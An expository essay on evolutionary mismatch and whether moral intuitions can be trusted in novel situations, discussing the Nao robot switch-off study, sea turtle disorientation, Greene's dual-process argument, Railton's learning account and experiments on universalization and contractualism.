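# Evolutionary Mismatch and Human Moral Intuitions in Novel Situations

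## What evolutionary mismatch is and how it applies to moral judgement

Evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped an organism survive and reproduce in the environment where it evolved does harm in a new one. Biologists use the idea to explain why fearless island birds die out when predatory mammals arrive, and medical researchers use it to explain some diseases of rich countries. Psychologists and philosophers have applied it to moral intuitions, which are quick judgements of right or wrong made without conscious reasoning. Humans acquired these intuitions while dealing with one another, mostly face to face, but now apply them to talking machines and to policies that affect billions of people not yet born.

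In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot. They planned a week's activities with it and answered questions about whether they preferred pizza or pasta, while an experimenter in another room secretly chose its replies. Then a voice over the loudspeakers told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot immediately begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of those 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Among those who switched it off, the plea roughly doubled the average delay, from 4.7 seconds to 10.

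Some of the thirteen gave reasons that sound moral, saying they felt sorry for Nao or did not want to act against his will. Others were curious about what would happen next or afraid of doing something wrong with the equipment, so the count overstates how many acted out of pity. Surprise probably explains part of the delay too. People paused longest, 14 seconds on average, when a robot that had behaved like a machine suddenly pleaded. The researchers had expected the longest pauses to follow a friendly, joking conversation.

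Nao had no will to act against, since its plea was scripted. But attachments to software can now run much deeper than one formed in ten minutes. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities of people with AI companions, found that when a company changed or closed the service, users described grief comparable to losing a human being. The grief was intense where users saw the companion as most like a person. A Chinese rule against AI services "that lead to emotional dependence" took effect in July 2026, and Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) quotes users describing an "emotional void". Motives are mixed here too. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the campaign to save OpenAI's model GPT-4o, found that many users simply resented losing a tool they had built their work around. But concern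 for machines can compete with concern for people. *Robot saved, people take the hit*, a summary by the Munich university LMU of research led by Sari Nijssen and Markus Paulus, reports that some people would endanger human lives for a robot's sake in certain circumstances.

It is hard to say whether the students who pitied Nao made a mistake. Nobody would want to stop pitying frightened people, but Nao is so unlike a person that the same reaction may not be trustworthy, and it is unclear how anyone could tell.

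### The old environment, the new environment and the trait

The term "mismatch" is easily applied to any behaviour that looks odd in modern life, so Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024) set out criteria for it in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*. On their account, a claim of mismatch must name a trait (T), the ancestral environment in which it evolved (E1), and a new environment in which it does relatively worse (E2). T need not have been useful in E1. The loss of fear in island birds, for example, may have saved them energy or may have been neutral, like the loss of sight in cave fish, but it became disastrous once predators arrived.

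Sea turtles are the clearest example. T is a hatchling's tendency to crawl towards light and away from tall dark shapes. E1 is an unlit beach at night, where the light comes off the water and the dark shapes are dunes. E2 is the same beach with houses and street lamps behind it. In *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026) measured the result on the Gulf coast of Florida. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests between 2018 and 2023, and at 377 of them (36%) the tracks of at least five hatchlings led the wrong way. Only 39% of the disoriented hatchlings reached the water, and some ended up on roads and in car parks. Disorientation was more common on nights with little moonlight, which fits the explanation, since lamps stand out more against a dark sky.

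A turtle hatchling that crawls into a car park can see and move normally. It follows the rule hatchlings have always followed, which is to head towards brightness, but brightness no longer leads it to the sea.

A mismatch explanation can be tested, and the best evidence often comes from changing the cue. Lloyd and colleagues describe work by Horváth and others on water insects that lay their eggs on solar panels. The researchers suspected that the insects find water by the polarised light it reflects, and they found that the panels polarise light even more strongly than water does. Adding white, non-polarising borders made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. The researchers had used a guess about the insects' past to make a prediction about the present that could easily have failed, and few claims about the human mind have support this strong.

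### Which past, and what counts as harm

Strictly, an ancestral environment (E1) is the set of selection pressures that acted on one particular trait, so it differs from trait to trait. Lloyd and colleagues give examples from very different times. RuBisCO, the enzyme that fixes most of the carbon in living things, evolved before the air contained much oxygen and still reacts badly with it. Some genes that affect human appetite are old enough that nematode worms share them, while the ability of some adults to digest milk dates from the last few thousand years. Conditions could also vary within an E1, and a trait that helped in some places and hurt in others could still spread if its net effect was positive. Popular accounts tend to picture E1 as the African savannah, a shorthand that does little harm and has some basis. Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*,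 place the evolution of most human psychological mechanisms in the long period when people lived as hunter-gatherers in small groups of kin, which they estimate at about 99% of human history.

Harm needs as much care as the past does. Biologists usually measure it in fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring. Egeland (2024), in *Mismatch Resistance and the Problem of Evolutionary Novelty*, offers a strict version. Suppose for simplicity that reproduction is asexual, and let W be the fitness of an individual with the trait, so that W = 1 means exact replacement. Mismatch then requires two things:

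- in the ancestral environment, W > 1;
- in the actual environment, W < 1.

Other definitions require only that fitness be lower than in some reference environment. One uses the best possible environment as the reference, but Egeland objects that this would make every organism mismatched all the time. Lloyd and colleagues also count a loss of welfare as mismatch, even when fitness hardly changes, as with a painful disease of old age.

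For moral questions, the choice of measure matters a great deal, because what increases fitness can differ from what people value. Li and colleagues treat the two as separate. Both measures give the same result in their account of the taste for sugar. The rule "prefer and eat the sweetest-tasting things" once led people to fruit and honey, but now leads them to sweets and fizzy drinks, which is bad for both their fitness and their health. Contraception lowers fitness but gives people who do not want children what they want. A manager who hires a nephew over a better candidate may well be helping to spread his own genes, but most people still think such nepotism is wrong.

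The same test can be applied to the robot. T might be a readiness to treat anything that speaks and pleads as someone with a will. E1 would be a world in which only human beings did so, and E2 a laboratory with the robot Nao in it. Horstmann and colleagues draw on a similar theory from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who argued that people respond socially to machines because for thousands of years only other people showed rich social behaviour. The experiment provides good evidence that the plea had an effect in E2, since it compared people who heard it with people who did not. It doesn't show that T evolved in E1, because the participants were students in their early twenties who had also spent two decades learning that voices belong to people, and this could explain their response.

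Leaving a robot on also does no harm in the biological sense, because it won't lead anyone to have fewer children. Anyone who thinks the students made a mistake must be using a different standard, perhaps the social function of pity, the moral truth about robots, or what the students themselves would conclude on reflection. Mismatch can explain why a reaction occurs in an unusual situation, but calling that reaction a moral mistake requires a further premise that biology does not supply.

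### Where moral intuitions come from

The doubt about the students' E1 applies generally, because at least three processes shape moral intuitions. Natural selection acts on inherited dispositions over many generations. Cultural transmission passes on norms and habits through upbringing, imitation and teaching. Individuals also learn during their own lives from the consequences of lying, hitting or sharing. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) treats all three as trial and error on different time scales. An animal born with a fear of its predators benefits from the trial and error of earlier generations, in which animals without that fear were less likely to survive and reproduce.

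Each process has its own past, so an intuition can be out of date relative to one of these pasts but not another. Culture alone can produce a mismatch. Lloyd and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Putnam's study of Italy, which gave power to its regions in the 1970s. The new governments worked better in the north, where habits of cooperation among equals went back to the trade guilds, than in the south, where people had long ago learned under a military empire to compete for the favour of superiors. Those habits were about a thousand years old, far too recent to need a genetic explanation. Similarly, a child who grows up talking to machines every day has the same evolutionary past as the students who met Nao in 2018 but a different personal one.

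Greene adds that any of these processes yields good intuitions only if the learner gets a representative set of cases and feedback that matches the values they will later want to serve. In his fishing example, practice in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but be of little use for ice fishing in Manitoba. Feedback from an instructor who praises the wrong catch teaches bad intuitions wherever the learner fishes.

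Most evolutionary accounts of morality start from a puzzle about altruism. An organism that helps others to its own detriment should leave fewer descendants than one that accepts help and gives none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* sets out the main solutions. Biologists devised them to explain biological altruism, which is defined only by its effects on reproduction, but they may also explain how people came to care about others for their own sake.

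Kinship is the best understood. In W. D. Hamilton's theory, selection can favour helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the degree of relatedness, *b* is the relative's reproductive gain and *c* is the helper's reproductive loss. For a full sibling *r* is one half, so the gain must be more than twice the loss; for a first cousin it must be more than eight times the loss. Parental love and the conviction that family comes first fit this pattern. But people cannot perceive relatedness directly, so they must rely on cues. On the usual account, one cue is having grown up together. In a close parallel with the hatchlings, unrelated children raised in the same small groups on Israeli kibbutzim later showed little sexual interest in one another, much as siblings do.

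Reciprocity extends cooperation to non-relatives who meet repeatedly. Helping someone benefits the helper if the favour is later returned, so theorists connect gratitude with the urge to return a favour, resentment with the urge to stop helping a cheat, and guilt with the urge to repair a relationship before the other side gives up on it. Reputation extends cooperation further through what biologists call indirect reciprocity, in which a helper gains because onlookers hear of the help and become willing partners. Shame and concern for a good name make sense in that setting. Indignation moves people to punish wrongdoers, which may keep a whole group honest, but punishment is harder to explain because the punisher bears the burden while everyone else shares the benefit. Some theorists explain it by competition between groups, others by the reputation that punishers earn.

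All of this presupposes that people can recognise their relatives, that their partners will still be there next year, that witnesses will talk, and that offenders are within reach. None of these conditions holds when the question is a policy for people who will live three centuries from now.

How much of morality the evolutionary account explains is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as uncontroversial that evolution contributed in some way to the general capacity for moral judgement, but leaves open whether that capacity is an adaptation or a by-product of general intelligence. In either case, people could still reach some moral beliefs by reasoning. The belief that a distant stranger's suffering matters, for example, is hard to explain by kinship or the hope of a returned favour, and people may hold it because they have thought about suffering and noticed that distance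 makes no difference to it. The evolutionary account is therefore better supported as an explanation of moral emotions than of any particular moral verdict.

### Two terms from machine learning, and four positions

Engineers who train AI models have a problem that seems similar, called distribution shift, in which the inputs a system receives in use differ from the ones they trained it on. An example is using a program at night when it learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs.

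Misgeneralization occurs when a system behaves correctly on its training inputs but wrongly on new ones. The system still acts competently, rather than breaking down or acting at random, but it does something nobody wanted. A sea turtle hatchling that crawls quickly towards a street lamp instead of the sea illustrates this.

Traits do not always fail in new conditions. Egeland applies the term "mismatch resistance" to traits that have stayed useful as environments changed, and suggests that variable conditions favour them because rigid responses do badly when the surroundings keep changing. The climate and landscape of East Africa changed drastically while the human line was evolving there, which may help explain why people cope with so much that their ancestors never encountered. Moral intuition could be as rigid as the hatchling's crawl, or it could share that flexibility, and much of the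 disagreement about new moral problems is about which of these is closer to the truth.

Greene holds that people should trust conscious reasoning over intuition on unfamiliar problems, meaning problems with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) attacks the notion of unfamiliarity central to this view. The philosopher Peter Railton replies to Greene that intuitions come from flexible learning over a lifetime and can carry real knowledge into new situations. Critics of mismatch theories in ethics also draw on Railton's view. The bioethicist Leon Kass defends deep aversion as possible evidence of a wrong, even when nobody can say what the wrong is. Defenders of debunking arguments go further than Greene. They argue that a moral belief loses its support if the process that produced it does not track the truth, however familiar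 the case.

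## The case for distrusting intuition on unfamiliar problems

Greene's case against trusting intuition on unfamiliar problems starts by comparing the brain to a camera. *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (Greene, 2014) argues that moral intuitions are like a camera's automatic settings and conscious reasoning is like its manual mode. Automatic settings, such as "portrait" and "landscape", are quick and usually work. Manual mode, in which the photographer adjusts everything by hand, is slow and easy to get wrong, but it can handle shots the manufacturer didn't plan for. In a talk published as Edge's *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, Greene gives the example of a blurred subject off to one side in low light.

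Psychologists call this a dual-process theory. Each kind of process has its uses. A bystander who sees a child drowning does better to jump in at once than to weigh reasons. But if the attempt would only kill the bystander too, as Dale points out, she needs conscious thought to hold her back. Most hard decisions involve both processes. Someone who thinks about a dilemma for an hour can overrule a feeling of horror, but can't make it go away.

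The comparison slightly understates how much intuition can learn, because a camera's settings never change after it leaves the factory. Greene later accepted that a better comparison would be a smart camera, which adjusts its settings according to the photographs its owner keeps and deletes. The photographer still has to take the next picture with the settings the camera has learned so far.

Experiments with rats suggest why old settings can persist. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it elsewhere until it loses interest in food, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, although it no longer wants the food. Following the psychologists Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman, Greene explains this as model-free learning, which attaches a good or bad feeling directly to an action based on how that action turned out in the past.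 Model-based learning instead tracks what leads to what, so a rat using it would expect the lever to produce unwanted food and would not press it.

Greene thinks that many moral feelings are model-free, meaning that they attach to types of action based on how those actions turned out in the past. People recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge because violence has nearly always ended badly, and they still recoil when a philosopher stipulates that this push will save five lives. More sophisticated learning would not remove the problem, because the feeling would still attach to the action, whatever its consequences this time.

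### The No Cognitive Miracles Principle

With its steps spelled out, the argument of the 2014 paper runs as follows:

1. Automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them.
2. Genes, culture and personal experience are the only known ways for that to happen.
3. On an unfamiliar problem, by definition, people lack adequate experience of all three kinds.
4. Reliably good intuitions about an unfamiliar problem would therefore be a "cognitive miracle".
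5. Conscious reasoning can deal with new problems, because it can start from a goal and work out how to reach it.
6. On unfamiliar moral problems, then, people should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious, controlled reasoning.

Greene calls the last step the No Cognitive Miracles Principle. It allows that intuition may sometimes be right about a new problem and is usually a good guide to everyday life. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues, from research on moral rules of thumb, that intuitions about exotic cases are especially likely to mislead.

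The first four steps are hard to dispute, but partly because of the word "inadequate". If inadequate experience means too little experience to make intuition reliable, step 4 is true by definition, and the difficulty is deciding which problems are unfamiliar.

Step 5 is easier to attack, because a new problem can make intuition worse without making reasoning any better. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot detect. The rat will die whether it follows habit or a map, because the poison isn't on the map. He answers that a map can at least be updated with new information, and that people, unlike rats, can tell one another what their maps leave out. He also warns that long deliberation doesn't reliably filter out bad intuitions and may end in a compromise between good and bad ones. So besides thinking for longer, people need some idea of how their intuitions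 are likely to go wrong.

### From the principle to consequentialism

Greene also draws the more ambitious conclusion that the science favours consequentialism, the view that only consequences ultimately make actions right or wrong. Its main rival here is deontology, which holds that rights and duties limit what people may do, even to achieve the best results.

The No Cognitive Miracles Principle doesn't choose between them. In *Greene contra Ethics*, a set of lecture notes, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill rebuilds the argument so that it stops early. His version concludes only that philosophers can't establish knowledge by starting from judgements about unfamiliar scenarios that they have not inferred from anything else. Butterfill notes that the same reasoning extends to moral principles that people accept without inference, and consequentialists rely on some of those. To get further,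 Greene needs four more premises:

- Automatic emotional responses mainly support deontological judgements, and conscious reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones. Greene calls this the Central Tension Principle.
- The moral problems in dispute are unfamiliar.
- The arguments of deontological philosophers add no independent support to the intuitions they defend.
- Consequentialism's own starting points are not intuitions of the suspect kind.

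Part of the evidence for the Central Tension Principle comes from brain scans of people judging moral dilemmas. Greene and his colleagues linked deontological judgements to six regions associated with emotion, and consequentialist judgements to three associated with reasoning. Dale reviews later research on these regions and finds the division much less clear. By his count, only one of the six, the posterior cingulate cortex, is associated solely with emotion, and it is also one of the three reasoning regions. This weakens the evidence from the scans, though dual-process theory also has behavioural support.

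Greene claims that philosophers are rationalising. Many defend the doctrine of double effect, which says that harm is harder to justify when someone intends it than when they merely foresee it as a side effect. He cites an experiment in which philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine if they had first seen a particular kind of trolley case, as we would expect if they were fitting the principle to their gut reactions.

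Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, replies that Greene never discusses the reasons philosophers actually give. Warren Quinn, for instance, defends the doctrine of double effect by arguing that someone who harms a person as a means treats that person as material for their own plans, which is a bad way for free and equal people to treat each other. Quinn may be wrong, but his argument does more than summarise intuitions about trolley cases. The experiment shows that some philosophers' confidence in the doctrine is less stable than it should be, but it does not show that there is no good argument for the doctrine.

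Greene admits that every moral view, including consequentialism, rests on some bare judgement of value, such as that happiness is good. He thinks this judgement is safer than the suspect intuitions because it concerns a goal, which people can pursue in many different situations, while those intuitions concern particular kinds of action. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the judgement has authority. Genes, culture and experience shaped people's concern for happiness too, in a world without populations of trillions. A defender of rights could accept everything Greene says about rats and still ask why the concern for happiness should be exempt from the same distrust.

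Lott objects more broadly that the science contributes nothing to the argument. Greene also proposes a "direct route" from science to ethics, which he illustrates with incest. Suppose that the urge to condemn incest evolved to prevent birth defects, and that two siblings, separated in childhood, fall in love as adults and take precautions against having children. Greene concludes that people ought not to condemn them if there is no other reason to do so. Lott answers that this conclusion depends entirely on whether there is another reason. If someone can say what is wrong with the relationship, the evolutionary explanation doesn't refute that reason. If nobody can, the condemnation was already hard to defend without the science. He thinks the same dilemma defeats the argument for consequentialism.

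This is a good objection to the ambitious conclusion, but a weaker one to the modest conclusion. Lott assumes that a moral inclination counts for nothing until someone gives a reason for it. Few people hold their everyday judgements to that standard. If an act seems cruel to them, they take that as some evidence that it is wrong, and if such impressions are evidence, it matters whether their source is reliable in the case at hand. Lott himself accepts that psychologists can discover when people's judgements respond to things those people would call irrelevant.

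### Small groups and global problems

Greene's main examples are dilemmas and public controversies. *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012), an article drawn from their book of the same name, applies a similar argument to the survival of civilisation. For most of human history, they write, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected a few acres. It has always been easier to kill than to save a life, and everyday morality developed around that fact. People feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help, feel responsible in proportion to what they seem to have caused, and care most about the near future and those close to them. In a village, these feelings protected people from one another reasonably well.

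Climate change triggers none of these feelings. Each person's emissions make no visible difference, the worst effects fall on strangers and people not yet born, and billions of others share the blame. Savulescu and Persson compare the problem to a common pasture. A herdsman who grazes fewer cattle gains nothing unless enough of the others do the same. In a large group, he has little reason to trust them and little chance of catching those who cheat.

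Democracy may not correct a bias that most voters share. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem, which says that a large electorate will almost certainly choose correctly if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. With 10,001 independent voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias towards the near future lowers each voter's accuracy to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

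Their remedy also differs from Greene's. *Climate Change*, an essay that draws on their book, describes the difficulty as getting people to do what they already agree they should. More reasoning won't help much with that, so Savulescu and Persson call for research into moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, genetic changes or devices to strengthen moral motivation alongside ordinary moral education. They concede that the research has barely begun and that the people in charge of it would have the same defects it is meant to cure.

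The diagnosis is the weak point of the argument. Perfectly rational herdsmen who cared only about themselves would overgraze the pasture wherever their psychology came from, so a failure to cut emissions is poor evidence for an evolved bias in particular. The failure does show that human concern for distant people is too weak to overcome the incentives. But Savulescu and Persson offer nothing like the solar-panel experiment, in which researchers changed the cue and the behaviour changed with it.

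Cosmides and Tooby (2006), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, come closer to that standard. They start from how hunter-gatherers share food. Hunting depends heavily on luck. Among the Aché of Paraguay, hunters who make a genuine effort come home with nothing four times in ten. The whole band shares meat, which makes up for a hunter's bad days. Gathering depends more on effort, and families mostly keep what they gather. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people evolved two rules, one for helping victims of bad luck and another for refusing to help those who won't make an effort.

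If they are right, the same pattern should appear in people who have never foraged. Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues tested this on students in Japan and the United States and found them more willing to share money that came from a windfall, even when the effort involved was the same. The students' political views didn't explain the difference. Cosmides and Tooby also notice that Americans who disagree about aid to the homeless rarely question the two rules and instead argue about whether homeless people are unlucky or lazy.

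Such rules cause trouble when voters turn them into laws for millions of strangers. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of rent control, which seems to make the fortunate share with the unfortunate but can also discourage landlords from building and letting homes. Their main evidence is a 1990 comparison of American cities, in which those with rent control had more homelessness. This is weak evidence, because a housing shortage could easily cause both rent control and homelessness. They are more careful about pollution, saying they have no opinion on whether fines or tax breaks work better. People who contribute to a common project become angry at those who don't, so campaigners for clean air may prefer fining polluters to giving tax breaks to firms that pollute less, whether or not fines work better.

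Whatever the merits of rent control, this kind of argument has an advantage over Greene's because it doesn't depend on settling a dispute between moral theories. If voters want the poor to have homes but pass a law that leaves more of them homeless, they have failed by their own standard. However, the argument only covers cases in which people agree on the goal, and many new moral problems are disputes about what the goal should be.

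### Telling which problems are unfamiliar

To follow Greene's advice, people have to know which problems are unfamiliar. He suggests that a problem is probably unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, as global terrorism and much of bioethics do, or if people disagree about what to do even when they agree on the facts.

Dale finds the idea of an unfamiliar problem too vague to use. One of Greene's examples is learning to drive, yet learners can already judge distances and coordinate hand and eye, and most have spent years as passengers. Greene also says that culture has taught people to fear guns, which are also a recent invention. Every problem has some familiar parts, and no two decisions are exactly alike. Familiarity also varies from person to person. The daughter of climate scientists may have thought about the long-term future since childhood, while her neighbour has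 never considered it. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the idea.

That goes too far, because Greene's principle is that people should rely *less* on intuition, so familiarity can come in degrees and needs no sharp boundary. Dale also tends to treat having thought about a problem as being familiar with it. Greene requires trial and error, and the scientists' daughter has never seen how her moral judgements about the year 2300 turn out. She may know far more than her neighbour without having better-trained intuitions about what people owe to those alive then.

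Butterfill raises a deeper difficulty in *Cognitive Miracles*, another part of his lecture notes. Chess experts see good moves at a glance, even though chess seems an unfamiliar problem for a creature that evolved on the savannah. Greene's definition allows for this, because the experts have had years of practice. Cartoons are a harder case, because someone who has never seen one can still follow the movements of the objects in it straight away. The fast processes that track physical objects seem to apply a rough theory of motion, in which a moving thing carries a force that gradually runs out. The theory is false, but it is general enough to give good predictions about things nobody has seen before.

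If moral intuition applies a general principle, such as that unnecessary suffering is bad, it could be right about a kind of creature no human has ever met, but if it responds to cues such as faces and voices, it could go badly wrong. Whether a problem counts as unfamiliar therefore depends on how the intuition works, and nobody yet knows how moral intuitions work. Greene grants that some may rest on unconscious models, but he expects these to be inflexible too, just as a new rule of grammar would go on sounding wrong to a native speaker.

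Butterfill suggests that people can get by without this knowledge. He cites the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who proposes a test similar to Greene's, that people should trust an intuition only if it rests on representative experience and plenty of valid feedback. Chess players' intuitions pass easily because players find out whether they have won. The test is harder to apply in ethics, where the feedback is often other people's approval. Greene points out that this approval may teach someone only what the people around them find acceptable.

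Greene's other sign is disagreement, which we can use without a theory of how intuition works. If two people accept the same facts but have opposite intuitions about what to do, at least one of them is wrong. Unless they can find out which, both should trust their intuitions less. This advice is reasonable, but Greene overstates it when he says that conflicting intuitions must be wrong at least half the time, which is true only when the two sides are equal in number. If nine people in ten share an intuition, perhaps only the tenth is mistaken.

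Disagreement is also a poor guide to unfamiliarity. As Dale says, people often disagree about familiar problems; families have long argued over inheritances. Taking agreement as a sign that a problem is familiar is a more worrying error, because an evolved response that nearly everyone shares will produce agreement even when it misfires. Turtle hatchlings on a lit beach, for example, can all crawl towards the car park instead of the sea.

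## The case that moral intuitions are learned and adapt to new situations

Support has declined for the idea that moral intuitions are a fixed set of Stone Age responses, even among people who distrust those intuitions. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, a survey of the field, describes a shift from strong claims about innate morality towards an interest in moral learning. Greene once suggested that the horror of pushing a man off a footbridge was largely inborn, but he now thinks learning plays the dominant role. He and Peter Railton still disagree about how much trust learned intuitions deserve.

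In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) argues that affect, the brain's system of feelings, is a flexible learning system that keeps revising its estimate of how good or bad the available options are. In his main example, which is invented, a defence lawyer in a murder trial has overwhelming evidence on her side but senses that she is losing the jury. A feeling she can't fully explain leads her to drop her usual detached manner and speak from the heart, and she wins. The feeling draws on years of watching how people react, and it can't be a reflex because it goes against her habits.

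### How feelings could learn

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) describes a mechanism in which the brain predicts how an action will turn out, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the difference to correct the next prediction. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys suggest that the brain tracks the size of a reward separately from the risk of not getting it, then combines the two to compare options. In people, similar error signals respond to food, money, and whether someone proves trustworthy.

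Learning of this kind can also prepare an animal for situations it has not met before. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, the brain cells that map the maze become active again, and the paths they trace include shortcuts the rat has never taken. Railton thinks people explore social life in a similar way, by imagining an act from several points of view, including how it would look to others and how they would defend it afterwards. In his view, the result reaches consciousness as a feeling that the act is right or wrong. An intuition about a new case would then be a forecast, which could be a good one if the new case resembles old ones in the ways that matter.

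Some children reach moral views that nobody around them has rewarded, so approval at home can't be the only way they learn such views. From about the age of six, a few children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they cite animal suffering more often than children from vegetarian families do.

Even a crude habit like the rat's lever-pressing eventually responds to experience. Railton flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs even when he is going down to replace the dead bulb, but if the light stayed broken for weeks, he would lose the habit and perhaps start picking up a torch. If moral feelings work like this, they should change when people have new experiences or see a case from a new angle.

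Railton has tried the second of these informally with his ethics students. He asked whether a self-driving car should swerve to save five pedestrians if this meant hitting a wall and killing the rider. Only 38% said yes. At the next class he asked whose position they had imagined themselves in, and two thirds said they had been inside the car. After they saw that result, 57% said yes to the original question, and a week later 63% did. The poll had fewer than 40 students and no control group, and students could see how their classmates had voted, so some may have followed the majority. It is evidence that intuitions about a new technology can move quickly, but Railton also needs evidence that they improve, and nothing had happened to show that the later answer was better.

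His other, much larger example is prejudice against gay people, which lasted for centuries in many societies and which some psychologists traced to an evolved disgust. Then more gay people began to live openly, and heterosexuals found that they already had gay colleagues, friends and relatives. Attitudes changed within a few decades, most of all among the young, and so did measures of implicit bias. If evolved disgust caused the prejudice, it did little to prevent this change.

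Greene accepts the example but doubts that it is typical. Gay people are born into all kinds of families, including hostile ones, whereas a white couple with strong racial prejudices will not unexpectedly have a Black child. Contact that nobody had to seek out may explain why attitudes toward gay people changed faster than racial attitudes.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

A second group of researchers thinks people can work out moral rules for situations they have never faced. They draw on contractualism, the view that right actions are those permitted by rules that everyone affected could agree to. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied one simple way to find such rules, which is to ask what would happen if everyone felt free to act in a certain way. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did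 act that way. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to become one and few people want to.

In the main experiment's scenario, twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a new hook goes on sale that catches far more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will be gone by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and asks the others about it. In one version, none of them is interested. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it but have decided not to because of the fish. In both versions, John knows he will be the only one using the hook, so he will do no harm. Yet 76% of participants thought it was acceptable for him to use it when nobody else was interested, and only 44% did when everybody was.

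The researchers' model of these judgements compares two imaginary worlds:

P = 1 / (1 + e^x), where x = τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β

P is the probability that someone judges the act acceptable. U(0) is how well things go if nobody does it, and U(n) is how well they go if all *n* people who want to do it do. The number τ sets how much the difference counts, and β sets how strict the person is in general. If all *n* people using the new hook would empty the lake, U(0) is far above U(n), so x is large and P falls towards zero. Someone who cared only about actual consequences would compare U(0) with U(1), where only John uses the new hook, and would give the same answer in both versions.

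Participants might instead have taken the neighbours' restraint as a sign of a local rule against the hook. A further experiment tested this by keeping the neighbours the same whether or not the lake could collapse. All wanted the hook but stayed loyal to traditional fishing, and none knew of any danger to the fish. John's act was acceptable to 93% of participants when the lake could not collapse, compared with 51% when it could. Self-interest doesn't explain the pattern either. In another version John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would kill the fish if everyone used it but would not hurt his business. Participants still objected more when many others wanted the oil.

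Children show signs of the same thinking. The researchers told 191 children aged four to eleven about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more willing to allow it when no other child wanted a stone. The effect was small, and of the 180 who heard both versions of the story, 143 gave the same answer each time.

Most adults didn't universalise either. When the researchers asked each participant about several numbers of interested people, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. Only 27% changed their answer, mostly at the point where the lake would collapse. The researchers also excluded 394 of the 1,000 participants in the main experiment and half of the 700 in this one for failing control questions. The results therefore show that some people think this way, but give little indication of how common it is outside the laboratory.

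It is also unclear whether participants reached their verdicts by intuition. The experiments did not measure how quickly people answered, and participants readily endorsed "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a reason. If they reached their verdicts by conscious reasoning, the experiments fit Greene's advice to reason consciously about unfamiliar problems. The results from young children suggest that the process needs no training in philosophy, but the children could also have been reasoning consciously.

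Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, have since built a general theory around the idea. On this theory, people would ideally settle each moral question by negotiation. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which applies the theory to AI systems, describes the ideal negotiators as rational and perfectly informed, with unlimited time. Since nobody can negotiate like this, people use approximations that take less effort, such as following a rule, estimating consequences or imagining what the others would accept. They are "resource-rational" in that they put in mental effort where the gain in accuracy justifies it. The theory predicts that people will think harder when more is at stake. Consistent with this, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, found that as the stakes rose in two moral dilemmas,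 more people set aside a general rule in favour of a more demanding method. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have started to model the imagined negotiation probabilistically.

If the theory is right, people can judge a new problem well without any extraordinary mental ability. Neither the participants nor their ancestors had any experience of the hook, but participants needed to know only what it did to the fish and how many people wanted it. A rule such as "fish as much as you like" may stop working when the technology changes, but people can still ask which rule would suit everyone now.

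The experiments made this easier than usual because the researchers told participants exactly how many hooks would ruin the lake. With a really new technology, often nobody knows the equivalent threshold. Answering the question also requires knowing who counts as "everyone". Participants considered the fishermen's interests, but the researchers did not ask them to consider the fish. Harry Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that the theory cannot easily explain many ordinary judgements about animals and people not yet born, since neither group can negotiate. Someone could imagine a trustee bargaining for them, but only after deciding that their interests count, and whether the interests of digital minds count is in dispute. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, a reply to Lloyd and other commentators, Levine,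 Chater and colleagues say that the criticism has helped clarify the theory's limitations, and they use it to revise the theory.

### Flexible dispositions and a disputed past

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell accept much of the evolutionary story but deny that evolved dispositions are rigid. They draw an analogy with water fleas, some species of which grow a thorny coat only when they detect chemicals associated with predators. Biologists call this plasticity, meaning that the same organism develops differently in different conditions. Buchanan and Powell suggest that human hostility to outsiders is plastic too. Signs of scarcity, competition between groups or infectious disease bring it out, while safety and plenty allow a more inclusive morality. If so, societies can improve moral behaviour by changing the conditions people live in, and have less need for the biomedical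 remedies that Savulescu and Persson want to explore.

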